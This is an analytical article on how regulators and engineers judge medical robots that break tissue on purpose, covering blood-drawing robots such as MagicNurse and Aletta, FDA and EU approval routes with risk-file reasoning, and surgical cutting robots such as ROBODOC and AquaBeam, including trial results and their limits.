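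Ninety volunteers said the nurse's draw hurt more than the robot's, 17 said the robot's hurt more, and 47 noticed no difference. They knew which draw was the robot's, so enthusiasm for it may have influenced some answers. The robot took 205 seconds, compared with 52 for the nurse. Of the 46 volunteers who did not want to use the robot again, 29 blamed the time it took and 17 the pain.

### When the robot failed in Zoucheng

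In April 2025, Zoucheng People's Hospital in Shandong province ran a similar comparison with the MNS R600, apparently a newer robot from the same Beijing company. The 63 volunteers were healthy people who had annual check-ups and had never used the robot. Each was to have a robotic and a manual draw within five minutes. A nurse with three years' experience did half of the manual draws, and the head of the blood collection team did the rest. The hospital reported that the robot succeeded on the first stick in 60 of 63 people (95.2%) and the nurses in 100%.

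The staff had told volunteers that if the robot failed, nobody would attempt a manual draw. This rule spared three people a second needle, but it makes the nurses' 100% success rate hard to interpret, because they apparently drew blood only from the 60 people with whom the robot had already succeeded. A nurse's attempt in the three failed cases would have been the most informative, showing whether the veins were difficult for everyone or only for the robot. The hospital could have asked volunteers beforehand whether they would accept a second needle, which patients who need a blood test usually get anyway if the first attempt fails.

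Even if the nurses had succeeded with all three, the trial would have been too small to show that they were better. If the two methods were equally reliable, three failures would all occur with the same method by chance one time in four.

The rule also suggests that the robot went first. A crossover trial normally randomizes the order, so half the participants start with each method. Otherwise, changes caused by the first draw or by sitting still can look like effects of the robot.

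The hospital weighed the tubes to see how well each method filled them. The clotting tubes should have received 2.7 ml of blood; the robot collected about 2.6 ml and the nurses about 2.4 ml. Nine laboratory measures differed between the robot's samples and the nurses', six of them related to clotting. Potassium was higher in the robot's samples, but lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme, was higher in the nurses'. Bursting red cells release both, so the results don't show that either method damaged more cells. The robot used a thicker needle (21-gauge, against the nurses' 22-gauge), which may explain some of the differences.

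The published percentages imply that, despite the robot's thicker needle, 28 people found the manual draw more painful, seven found the robot more painful and 25 felt no difference. These ratings exclude the three people in whom the robot failed, who had the most reason to rate it badly. After trying both, 16 of the 60 preferred the robot, up from three beforehand, and 20 still preferred a nurse. In Aletta's trial, 46.8% of patients preferred the robot, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal.

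Neither Chinese study reports how many people fainted, bruised badly or had an artery punctured. *Artificial intelligence in the pre-analytical phase*, a review of laboratory medicine, lists pain, bruising and vein injury as complications that better sensing might reduce. Of these, the Chinese results provide evidence only about pain.

### Approval and use

MagicNurse holds a Class III registration from China's National Medical Products Administration, according to Wang and colleagues, one of whom worked for the manufacturer. Class III is China's category for the highest-risk devices. The robot received its production license in 2020, six years before the FDA authorized Aletta.

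Hospitals have not used the robot heavily. At Zhongshan, about 17 people a day reached it, a number it could handle in an hour at the speed measured in the paired study. *Intelligent blood collection robot* reports that a hospital of Anhui Medical University installed three MagicNurse machines in 2023 and had served more than 5,100 patients by May 2024, or roughly five per machine per day. The review describes market acceptance as low in China and abroad.

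Some Chinese competitors are at a much earlier stage. In 2024 the makers of the Aixam robot reported 95% success in drawing blood from rats' tail veins, which averaged 0.61 mm across. Hitting such a small vein requires great precision, but animal tests show little about how well a robot handles a nervous patient who moves an arm. Such movement caused a quarter of MagicNurse's failures.

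## How regulators certify a robot that breaks skin

The FDA authorized Vitestro's blood-drawing robot, Aletta, on 19 August 2026. Nothing like it was on the US market, so the decision also created a legal category, and makers of other blood-drawing robots can now apply to have them included. Vitestro had been free to sell Aletta in the European Union for two years under a different procedure. Under both procedures, regulators accept that the robot will puncture the skin and judge whether the benefit justifies the puncture and the associated risks.

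### Weighing benefit against risk

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need. A device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III, the strictest, where it normally needs full premarket approval. Vitestro instead took the De Novo route, asking the FDA to put a new type of device in a lower class. The FDA agrees only if the probable health benefits of the intended use outweigh the probable risks. As FDA (2021) explained in an order on two wound-therapy units, a device belongs in class II if the general rules for all devices can't ensure its safety and effectiveness alone but can when combined with special controls.

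Under the De Novo test, an injury can be acceptable if the benefit is large enough, but even a trivial injury is unacceptable if the device does nothing useful. The contact limits for factory robots, by contrast, don't take benefit into account, so a robot that presses too hard on a forearm fails however useful it is.

The benefit of a blood draw is the sample, but a phlebotomist can usually get that too. Suppose B is the value of a sample, h the cost to the patient of one needle hole, s the chance of success and r the expected cost of any complications. A draw is then worth sB − h − r, whoever does it. Subtracting the phlebotomist's draw from the robot's gives

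(s_robot − s_human)B − (r_robot − r_human).

Aletta, a blood-drawing robot, punctures the skin just as a phlebotomist does, so a comparison between them depends only on differences in success and complications. The FDA described roughly these differences when it compared Aletta's success rate with that of phlebotomists and called its adverse events uncommon and mild. The agency also hopes for shorter waits where phlebotomists are scarce.

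### The new type of device

The new type, "robotic peripheral venous blood collection system", is in class II under regulation 21 CFR 880.6975. According to the FDA's *TPLC* database, which tracks devices over their life cycle, the system takes blood from peripheral veins for diagnosis. It uses robotics to help find the vessel, aim the needle or insert it, and may work "in an automated or autonomous manner".

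The definition is broad enough about autonomy that the Rutgers prototype, for which a doctor chose and marked the vein, would seem to fit it as well as Aletta does. It is much narrower about the injury. It excludes robots that take blood from an artery, put in a drip or collect blood from donors, even though a donor's needle goes into the same vein at the elbow.

Aletta's authorization is narrower still, covering adults in outpatient settings, with a supervisor trained in phlebotomy who may oversee up to three robots at once. Patient Care Online's *FDA Authorizes Aletta Robotic Blood Draw Device for Outpatient Use* (2026) notes that the FDA's announcement does not establish how well the robot works on children, hospital inpatients or emergency patients. Small children are an obvious group to leave out because they have small veins and may not keep still.

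The supervisor's job looks light on paper. MedTech Dive describes it as limited to checking tubes and responding to alerts. But someone also has to draw blood from the patients with whom the robot fails. In the Dutch trial, 11.5% of the people screened left the robot without a successful first stick. If three robots each take one patient and the same rate applies, the chance that at least one of the three needs a phlebotomist is

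1 − 0.885³ ≈ 0.31.

If the supervisor also does those draws, in nearly a third of such rounds they could have a needle in one person's arm while a robot has one in another's. A clinic could avoid this by keeping a second phlebotomist nearby, but that would reduce the promised saving in staff. 2 Minute Medicine calls the authorization deliberately narrow and lists oversight, escalation and liability among the questions it leaves to health systems.

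### Special controls

The special controls apply to every robot of the new type. The FDA announced that they cover labeling, performance testing and clinical testing, without giving the detailed requirements. De Novo orders normally name the risks to health and match each one with the measures that reduce it. For a blood-drawing robot, the pairs would probably look something like this, judging by how such robots are known to fail:

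| Risk | Likely control |
|---|---|
| The needle enters an artery or misses the vein | Bench tests of vessel detection and needle placement; clinical testing |
| The patient moves or faints | Tests of the needle release and stop functions; labeling that requires a supervisor |
| Infection | Tests of sterility and cleaning; cleaning instructions |
| A spoiled or underfilled sample | Clinical testing of hemolysis and tube filling |
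| The software fails | Software testing, including faults introduced on purpose |

The controls also give competitors an easier route to market. MedTech Dive reports that later blood-drawing robots can use the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device meets the special controls and is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then doesn't have to reassess the general idea of robotic blood draws. Equivalence could still be hard to show for a robot like MagicNurse, which has no Doppler check and would need another way to prove it avoids arteries.

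China put MagicNurse in its highest risk class rather than a middle one. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper on surgical technology by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, proposes a high-risk tier for anything that can start an irreversible action by itself. Devices in that tier could receive De Novo authorization but would also need rigorous randomized trials. A robot that decides when to insert a needle seems to belong in that tier.

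The FDA's class seems to fit a blood draw better. Nobody can undo a needle hole, but it closes by itself within days, whereas a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct may disable the patient for life. Irreversibility is a poor guide unless one also considers how severe the harm is. The white paper's argument about evidence is stronger, because Aletta's published trial had no human comparison group.

Guzman and colleagues also discuss how to regulate software that changes after approval. Vitestro could quickly alter Aletta's success rate by changing which vein depths or widths the robot accepts. Makers of AI devices can agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications, the tests they must pass and their likely effects. The FDA did not mention such a plan for Aletta. Without one, a significant change to how the robot chooses veins would probably require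 a new submission.

### The evidence and the American trial

The FDA says the clinical data included people with a range of skin tones and states of health, and people who described their veins as difficult, but it gave no figures. Patient Care Online notes that the announcement omits the study's size, its success rates, how the device was compared with phlebotomists, and the types of adverse event. According to epocrates, the data had not been published when the FDA made its decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the agency relied on the Dutch trial or whether it saw better evidence.

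Vitestro plans a multicenter trial in the United States before it starts selling its robot there, according to LabMedica's *Autonomous Robotic System Receives FDA Authorization for Blood Collection* (2026). Northwestern Medicine (2025) had already announced that it would take part in a trial of the robot's performance and safety, and Albert named the Mayo Clinic and Baylor Scott & White Health as further sites. The studies were then supposed to come before authorization, so the planned trial is either the same one, delayed, or a different one.

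According to LabMedica, the trial is partly meant to produce evidence that will persuade hospitals to adopt the robot. That would be a reasonable aim even if the FDA's file were excellent, since hospitals can't read it. But MedTech Dive reports that the Mayo Clinic took part in Vitestro's $70 million funding round in March 2026, so if it remains a trial site, the trial will not be wholly independent of the company's investors.

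### The risk file

Clinical trials show how often common failures occur, but for rare ones regulators depend heavily on the manufacturer's own analysis, which usually follows ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management for medical devices. The FDA recognizes the standard, and the EU lists it among those that support its device law. A company that follows it keeps a file of hazards, with an estimate of each risk, the measures taken against it and the risk that remains.

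ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to the health of people, or damage to property or the environment. It makes no exception for injuries that a procedure requires. A needle hole is an injury, so on a literal reading every successful blood draw harms the patient, even if it doesn't leave them worse off overall.

The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Many companies plot the two on a grid and mark some squares as unacceptable. The planned puncture of a vein is certain but trivial, so a company could list it as a harm and accept it, or treat it as part of the intended use and list only its unwanted consequences, such as an infection. The choice makes little difference for a blood draw, but a long surgical incision is both certain and serious, and listing it on a grid that ignored benefit would rule out the operation.

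The standard lets a company weigh a risk against the device's benefits only after trying to reduce the risk. The company first tries to remove the risk through design, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and then relies on warnings and training. If the risk is still above the company's limit and further reduction isn't practicable, the company may argue that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. For example, the company can't use the value of a diagnosis to justify a needle twice as thick as the sample requires, because it could use a thinner one. The company must also judge all the remaining risks together.

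The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) similarly requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Without that qualification, the rule could be read as barring a blood-drawing robot from using its needle, since any puncture carries some risk.

### Working through an arterial puncture

Companies normally keep their risk files confidential, so the example below uses invented probabilities to show the method. It compares the planned puncture with an accidental one.

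| | Planned puncture of a vein | Puncture of an artery |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sharp needle | Sharp needle |
| Sequence | The robot accepts a vein and enters it | The software mistakes an artery for a vein, or the needle passes through the vein into an artery beneath |
| Severity | Negligible | Moderate to serious, with heavy bleeding into the arm and sometimes pressure on a nerve |
| Probability | Certain in a successful draw | Six injuries needing treatment per million draws |
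| Control | A needle no thicker than necessary; pressure afterwards | Doppler, limits on needle travel, needle release, a supervisor who can press on the wound |
| Remaining risk | A small hole, in return for a sample | A rare injury, weighed against the benefit of the robot's use |

The six per million comes from two sequences. Suppose that ultrasound images alone would lead the software to choose an artery in one draw in 500, and that the Doppler check misses one in 100 of those mistakes. Suppose also that in one draw in 10,000 the arm moves and the needle goes through the vein into an artery below. If one arterial puncture in 20 causes an injury that needs treatment, the risk per draw is

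(1/500 × 1/100 + 1/10,000) × 1/20 = 0.000006.

The Doppler check cuts injuries from about 105 per million to six. Five of those six happen because the needle goes too far, which a Doppler check on the chosen vein does not prevent, so even a perfect check would prevent only one more injury per million. Engineers would do better to reject veins that lie directly over an artery, or to stop the needle sooner.

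Splitting the risk into factors also makes it possible to test. On these numbers, the robot punctures an artery in about one in 8,300 draws. A trial would need some 25,000 draws without an arterial puncture to support a rate that low, and only 1,633 people were punctured in the Dutch trial. But engineers can test the Doppler check without a needle. If they scan 300 arteries and the software recognizes every one, the miss rate is probably below 1%.

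The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that Doppler does as well on arteries that look like veins as on ordinary ones. Doppler measures a change in frequency,

Δf = 2f₀v cos θ / c,

where f₀ is the frequency sent out, v the speed of the blood, θ the angle between the beam and the flow, and c the speed of sound in tissue. When the beam meets the vessel at a right angle, cos θ is zero and the shift disappears. An artery that has weak flow or lies at an awkward angle could be missed far more often than one time in 100. A careful reviewer would want to know which arteries the company tested.

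### The European route

Vitestro received its CE mark in July 2024 and announced it that August. The company planned a limited release at selected hospitals, starting in the Netherlands and Denmark (Vitestro, 2024). Its chief executive, Toon Overbeeke, said the mark allowed hospitals to use autonomous technology for invasive procedures "independently", which is an overstatement because the robot works under a supervisor.

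The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Vitestro's announcement did not give Aletta's class, but it is probably IIa or IIb. The MDR puts powered devices that remove body fluids in class IIa, or in IIb if they do so in a potentially hazardous way.

Either class requires a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documents, including the risk file and the clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the device. The notified body then returns at least once a year to check the quality system.

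No EU agency makes a decision equivalent to the FDA's. The public also gets less information, because the MDR requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. If a blood-drawing robot is in a lower class, buyers depend on what the company and its researchers choose to publish.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act will add to the duties in the MDR. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Safety components include those whose failure would endanger someone's health, so software that picks the vein and rules out arteries almost certainly qualifies.

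As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development. Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it.

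Aletta may be exempt from most of the high-risk duties even after 2028. The amended law exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the start date, and one unit lawfully in use is enough to cover later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030, which might apply to robots in some public hospitals. Vitestro is also developing a next-generation robot, which would probably have to comply if it reached the market after August 2028.

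For robots that the Act does cover, it adds duties that address problems particular to AI, such as biased data, unpredictable behavior and vulnerability to attack. A manufacturer might have to show that its training images came from a suitable range of arms, keep logs, and design the robot so that the supervisor can understand its alerts and stop it. The manufacturer can record much of this in the risk file it already keeps. The Commission must specify by August 2027 which duties can be limited where device law already gives equal protection.

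The Act could end up applying less directly to these robots. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate proposal to move medical devices to the part of the Act under which most requirements apply to a product only through its own sector's law. The July amendment moved machinery there but not medical devices.

### What a certificate leaves undecided

The FDA and the notified body both judge a device for a stated use and do not assess individual patients. Suppose Aletta draws blood from two adults. One needs the result to set the dose of a drug, and the other is repeating yesterday's test because a doctor overlooked the result. Both draws fall within Aletta's authorization, and its sensors would not detect the difference. The doctor who orders the test, or a laboratory system that flags duplicates, must prevent the second draw.

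Clinicians can also be justified in using the robot for a draw outside its stated use. The FDA regulates the sale of devices and generally leaves the practice of medicine to clinicians, who may use an authorized device in other ways. An inpatient whose deep veins several nurses have failed to find might be better off with the robot, although there is less evidence for such patients and the hospital takes on more of the responsibility.

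The regulator's comparison with a phlebotomist leaves out the harm of the puncture because the patient would be punctured either way. The comparison doesn't help a patient whose test is a duplicate, because the alternative is no draw. The sample has no value, so B is zero and the draw is worth −h − r, which is a loss even if the robot hits the vein perfectly.

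## Surgical robots that carry out a cutting plan

A surgeon, unlike a regulator, can judge whether an injury is worthwhile for a particular patient. With some robots, the surgeon marks on a scan which tissue to remove, and the robot removes the tissue inside the mark. The boundary of the mark then separates useful injury from harmful injury. ROBODOC, which mills bone for artificial joints, and AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, both work this way.

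Let P be the set of points the surgeon marks for removal, and T the conversion from positions on the scan to positions in the operating room. The robot removes whatever occupies

T(P)

during the cut. This expression doesn't mention bone, tendon or nerve. Aletta has to check the vein itself before it inserts the needle, but a robot that follows a boundary needs to know only where its tool is. A robot that never leaves the boundary can therefore still harm the patient if the surgeon chose the wrong P, if T is inaccurate, or if something else has moved into the space.

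### From scan to bone

Surgeons first used ROBODOC in 1992, to cut the cavity in the thigh bone that holds the stem of an artificial hip. Without the robot, they make this cavity by hand, partly by hammering in a toothed rasp, which sometimes splits the bone. Surgeons later used the robot on knees too, and in 2014 its maker renamed it TSolution One.

*THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons in Singapore use the Robodoc robot in knee replacements. A computed tomography (CT) scan provides a three-dimensional model of the leg bones. The surgeon picks an implant and fits a virtual copy of it onto the model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. The implant's position determines the cut, since the robot has to remove the bone that the implant will replace.

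In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee in the usual way and drives pins into the thigh and shin bones. The pins connect the leg rigidly to the robot. The surgeon then touches a series of points on each bone with a probe, and software matches them to the model. A standard method is to find the rotation R and shift t that minimize

Σ d(Rqᵢ + t, S)²,

where the qᵢ are the touched points, S is the surface of the bone model and d is the distance from a point to that surface. This step, called registration, supplies T.

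The model can match the points closely and still be misaligned. If the points lie near each other, the model can rotate slightly without moving far from any of them. A 1° error shifts the cut by about 0.9 mm at 50 mm from the center of rotation, and by 2.6 mm at 150 mm, roughly the length of a hip stem.

Registration can itself require an injury. The first version of ROBODOC needed three locator pins, which surgeons had to put in before the operation. The later version replaced the pins with a probe thin enough to reach the bone through a puncture in the skin.

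During milling, the surgeon holds a control with a stop button. Sensors monitor the bone for movement. *Advanced surgical tool*, a review of surgical robots, describes a built-in protection program that suspends the operation and sounds an alarm. Two markers in the bone let the surgeon restore the alignment after a shift. If nobody intervenes, the tool stops cutting at the end of its programmed path.

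The FDA cleared ROBODOC for hip surgery in August 2008, 16 years after its first use, as substantially equivalent to earlier devices, including the da Vinci robot. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) cites two US trials in which patients' hip scores were equivalent after robotic and manual surgery. It also describes a study of 20 greyhounds in which the manual group had many fractures or cuts through the bone and the robotic group had none.

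### Torn tendons in the hip trial

A trial published five years before that clearance had less favorable results. In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 74 patients to ROBODOC and 80 to manual surgery. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), and surgeons finished those by hand. The robot's results below mostly cover the other 61 patients.

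| | Robot | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Mean angle between stem and thigh bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Mean operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Patients with a dislocated hip | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Second operation for repeated dislocation or limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot placed the implant more accurately, but 18% of its patients dislocated the new hip, compared with 4% in the manual group. The 18% figure excludes 13 failed cases, which breaks the randomization but doesn't explain the gap. Even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the robot's rate would be 11 of 74, or 15%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50.

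In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a ruptured gluteus medius tendon. This tendon connects a hip-steadying muscle to the top of the thigh bone, close to where the cutter goes in. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. The robot cut the planned cavity in the bone well, but the plan didn't include the tendon as something to remove or avoid.

It is less certain how the tendons tore, or how often. The surgeons saw the tears only in patients who needed another operation, who were the most likely to have a damaged tendon. The cutter also may not have been the only cause. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* points out that the robot's rigid leg holder keeps the hip in an extreme position, which might injure the same muscles. That study compared how 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 patients operated on by hand walked after six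 months, and found no significant difference in how far they moved the leg outward. With groups this small, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Manual surgery also causes injuries. A 2025 review, *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, found three ROBODOC studies that reported thigh bone fractures during manual operations, including one that reported five. Robotic milling seems to avoid most of these fractures, but it may put the muscle at risk instead.

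Newer figures for hip robots look better, but they conflict. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a review from October 2026, cites a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which hospitals readmitted 0.09% of patients for dislocation after robotic surgery, compared with 0.39% after manual surgery. Two months earlier, 93% of the delegates behind the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* had agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocation. Most of these patients probably had surgery with robots such as Mako, which let the surgeon move the tool and steer around a tendon. The figures are therefore weak evidence about robots that mill by themselves.

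### Alignment and soft tissue in the knee

The FDA cleared TSolution One for knees in October 2019. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) reprints the company's summary of the trial, which enrolled 115 patients at six US sites. The trial had no control group, so the company compared the results with published figures for manual surgery.

The main safety measure combined seven complications that together affect about 7.6% of patients. None of the trial's 115 patients had any of them. At a true rate of 7.6%, that would happen in about one in 9,000 trials of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Patient selection could explain some of it, because the trial excluded people with severe deformities or earlier open surgery on the same knee.

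The main measure of effectiveness was whether the leg's alignment was within 3° of the plan after three months. In 15 patients (13.0%), it was not. The company compares this with 32% in a review of 1,376 manual operations, but that figure counts deviation from a neutral leg axis rather than from a surgeon's plan. The two figures are comparable only if the surgeons always planned a neutral axis. In Singapore, Liow and colleagues found no misalignment of more than 3° in patients who had robotic surgery, and they cite several other studies with the same result.

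The cutter itself probably did not cause most of the 15 misses. A knee is roughly 75 mm wide, so tilting a cut by 3° removes nearly 4 mm more bone from one side than from the other, but the company says the robot is precise to less than a millimeter. Registration errors, uneven cement under the implant and inexact measurements on X-rays are more plausible causes, and a cutting test on a bench would not reveal any of them.

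Liow and colleagues write that TSolution One can't tell one kind of tissue from another, so the surgeon has to protect the soft tissue around the knee by holding tendons and ligaments out of the cutter's path or stopping the machine. The FDA lists the target of ROBODOC's device type as "hard tissue", but the robot can't check whether the tissue it is cutting is hard.

Surgeons appear to protect nearby tissue fairly well during robotic knee replacement. *Comparative Efficacy and Precision of Robot-Assisted vs. Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2025 analysis of randomized trials, found abrasion of the tendon below the kneecap in 3% of robotic patients and 1% of manual ones, and rupture in 3% and 2%. Total complication rates did not differ significantly. The analysis pools several robots, and surgeons guide the tool on most knee systems. *Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2024 comparison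 of seven systems, classes only TSolution One as active, meaning that it cuts by itself.

### Cutting the prostate on a live image

A cutting boundary set from a scan works for bone because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. AquaBeam, made by Procept BioRobotics, treats enlarged prostates that obstruct the flow of urine. The prostate is soft, so the surgeon draws the plan on a live image with the instrument already in place. Procept calls the treatment Aquablation. Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017) reprints the FDA's summary of the device and its trial.

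The surgeon passes the waterjet handpiece up the urethra and locks it to an arm on the bed rail. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* describes the next steps. An ultrasound probe goes into the rectum, and the surgeon uses its images to map the prostate. The surgeon locates the outer capsule, the neck of the bladder and the verumontanum (a small mound where the ejaculatory ducts open), then sets the angle and depth of the cut along the gland.

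There is no old scan to match to the body, which removes one source of error. The alignment still depends on two arms that hold the waterjet and the ultrasound probe in place relative to the bed, so a patient who slid could end up out of position even if neither arm moved.

The surgeon starts the jet with a foot pedal and watches the cut on the screen. Buttons on the motor unit raise or lower the pressure, and the required training covers how to override or stop the jet. Cutting took 3.9 minutes on average in the main trial, so the surgeon doesn't have much time to react.

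That trial, called WATER, compared AquaBeam with transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away by hand through the urethra. Researchers randomly assigned 116 men to AquaBeam and 65 to TURP. The men and the staff who followed them up didn't know which treatment each man had received.

Symptoms improved about equally after both procedures. On a 35-point scale, the average score fell from 22.9 to 5.9 after AquaBeam and from 22.2 to 6.8 after TURP. Scores improved 1.8 points more with the robot, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 points worse to 4.0 points better. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AquaBeam as no worse than TURP if the interval excluded a deficit of 4.7 points.

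Within three months, 25% of the AquaBeam group and 40% of the TURP group had a complication that counted toward the safety measure. Most of the difference came from retrograde ejaculation, in which semen flows back into the bladder. It persisted in 8 of about 71 sexually active men after AquaBeam and in 16 of 44 after TURP. Complications at the next grade of severity affected 16% of the AquaBeam group and 17% of the TURP group.

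This is probably the best case for specifying an injury by its boundary. Surgeons know roughly which tissue protects ejaculation, can see where it is on the ultrasound, and can leave it out of the cutting plan. The robot then follows the planned boundary more consistently than a surgeon cutting by hand from inside the urethra.

Even when the jet cuts exactly the right tissue, it can leave blood vessels open, because water doesn't seal them with heat. The surgeon then has to stop the bleeding with an electric current or a balloon. One AquaBeam patient in WATER needed a transfusion, and nobody in the TURP group did. *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care* (2025) reports transfusion rates of 2.1% to 2.5% in studies that included larger prostates. It also reports that 6% of AquaBeam patients and 12.3% of TURP patients in WATER needed further treatment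 within five years. Those percentages represent about seven and eight men, respectively, too few to settle which treatment lasts longer.

The FDA authorized AquaBeam in December 2017 through the De Novo route, as the first device of its type. Its special controls, which the agency later put into a regulation through its *Classification of the Fluid Jet System for Prostate Tissue Removal*, require makers to show in animals that the jet removes the target tissue without injuring what lies next to it. Makers must also measure how accurately the jet aims and test it on target and non-target tissue. Procept's tests included cutting potatoes and operating on eight beagles. In the dogs examined immediately afterward, the capsule of the prostate was intact.

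### Stopping partway through

Surgeons sometimes have to abandon a robot's plan. Liow and colleagues abandoned TSolution One in 10% of their operations and cite a study in which the figure was 22%. A common reason is that the robot registers the knee as outside its working range. The surgeon then finishes by hand.

Stopping protects the patient from a misplaced cut but can also cause problems. In Singapore, 3.2% of patients needed an early second operation because of technical errors after the team had abandoned the robot. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 31 people, so this was probably one patient, whose shin implant sat too far to the side and who needed another operation after 20 months. A bone-milling robot that stops early may leave a partly cut joint that a surgeon has to complete with different tools, rather than just the half-filled tube left by a blood-drawing robot.

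*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyzes 521 reports that the FDA received about hip robots from 2017 to 2021. Surgeons switched to manual technique in 71 of them. Patients were injured in 77 and had a further procedure in 38. More than half of the recorded problems were hardware failures during surgery, most often a broken impaction handle or platform. These figures are not complication rates, because the database doesn't record how many operations went well. They probably also underrepresent bad plans. A broken handle is obviously a device fault, but if a patient dislocates a hip a year after the robot cut accurately to plan, the surgeon may have no reason to report the robot.

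### When the plan is wrong

The knee trial measured how closely the result matched the plan, which is a fair test of a robot. But a patient benefits only if the plan was good, and surgeons don't always know what a good plan is. Liow and colleagues aim for a straight leg because several studies link alignment within 3° to better results and longer-lasting implants. Yet most trials of the robot found straighter legs but no significant difference in knee function. For hips, the Asia-Pacific experts write that the safe target for each patient is still undefined. A robot can't correct a poor plan, so it will reproduce the surgeon's mistakes.

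A plan can also be wrong because of something the image doesn't show. AquaBeam's instructions rule out men with known or suspected prostate cancer, who need a different treatment. If a doctor has missed the cancer, the patient will get the wrong operation even if the surgeon draws a sensible contour and the jet follows it exactly.

Some errors enter the plan before the surgeon draws anything. *A systematic review of robotic surgery* (2022) includes automatic segmentation, in which software labels the structures in a scan, among the steps researchers are automating. If the software places the edge of a bone 2 mm too far out, the surgeon may approve a faulty plan because it looks right on the screen. Checking the segmentation against the original scan is tedious, but easier before the operation than during cutting.

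### The FDA's robots by level of autonomy

Few surgical robots have cut by themselves. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 robots in the FDA's records from 2015 to 2023. They rated 42 (86%) at level 1, where the surgeon is in continuous control, and four (8%), including AquaBeam, at level 2. The three at level 3 (6%) were TSolution One, ARTAS iX (which harvests hair follicles) and a prostate biopsy robot. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

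The grades are debatable. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3 because its software designs a procedure for the individual patient. In Liow's account, the surgeon chooses and positions the implant, which sounds more like level 2. *Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 article, calls robotic bone milling level 4 because the robot carries out a whole programmed sequence while the surgeon only supervises. All three accounts describe robots doing much the same thing, and they differ mainly in how much of the planning they credit to the machine.

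The count is now three years old, but people still quote it as current. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats the 86% and 6% figures and gives suturing as an example of what level 3 robots can do, although none of the three level 3 robots in the count sutures.

The FDA has cleared more cutting robots since then. In August 2024 it cleared HYDROS, Procept's successor to AquaBeam (FDA, 2024). The trade list *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* (Surgical Robotics Technology, 2025) also includes the Monogram mBôs knee robot and the Dynamis spine robot. TMINI, a handheld knee robot from TSolution One's maker, received a further clearance in March 2026. In June the FDA (2026) cleared AquaBeam again, with its technology unchanged. It cleared Aletta in August.

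The trade list describes HYDROS's treatment planning as AI-driven, so the surgeon may start from a boundary that software has proposed rather than drawing one from scratch. Lee and colleagues note that robots at levels 2 and 3 limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review the planned actions. That safeguard works only if the surgeon examines the proposed boundary as carefully as one they drew themselves.

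## Surgical robots that learn to cut from demonstrations

Some experimental robots cut using a learned policy, a control program that engineers have trained on recordings of surgeons to turn camera images into movements. The policy moves the scissors roughly as surgeons did when the image looked similar, without using a boundary drawn on a scan.

### Imitation as a specification

Training begins with demonstrations. A surgeon performs a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements of the instruments. This gives pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is what the cameras showed at one moment and aᵢ is how the surgeon moved next. Engineers then adjust a neural network π until its movements are close to the recorded ones, by minimizing something like

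(1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖.

On new tissue, the robot feeds live images into the network, carries out the next second or so of predicted movement, and repeats with fresh images.

The formula has no term for harm. If the predicted movement ends 2 mm to the left of the surgeon's, the error counts the same whether the scissors are in empty space or next to an artery. The formula averages over all recorded moments, so the instant when the blades close counts no more than any other. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on robot recordings and surgical videos together. Its objective sums one imitation term for each source, and its only weight sets how much the videos count.

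A learned policy may still avoid harmful cuts, because the surgeons in the recordings avoided them. But the judgment about which injury is right is then implicit in the choice of examples. The examples are also much more useful for learning how to cut than for learning whether to cut, since whoever records them has already decided to cut the tissue.

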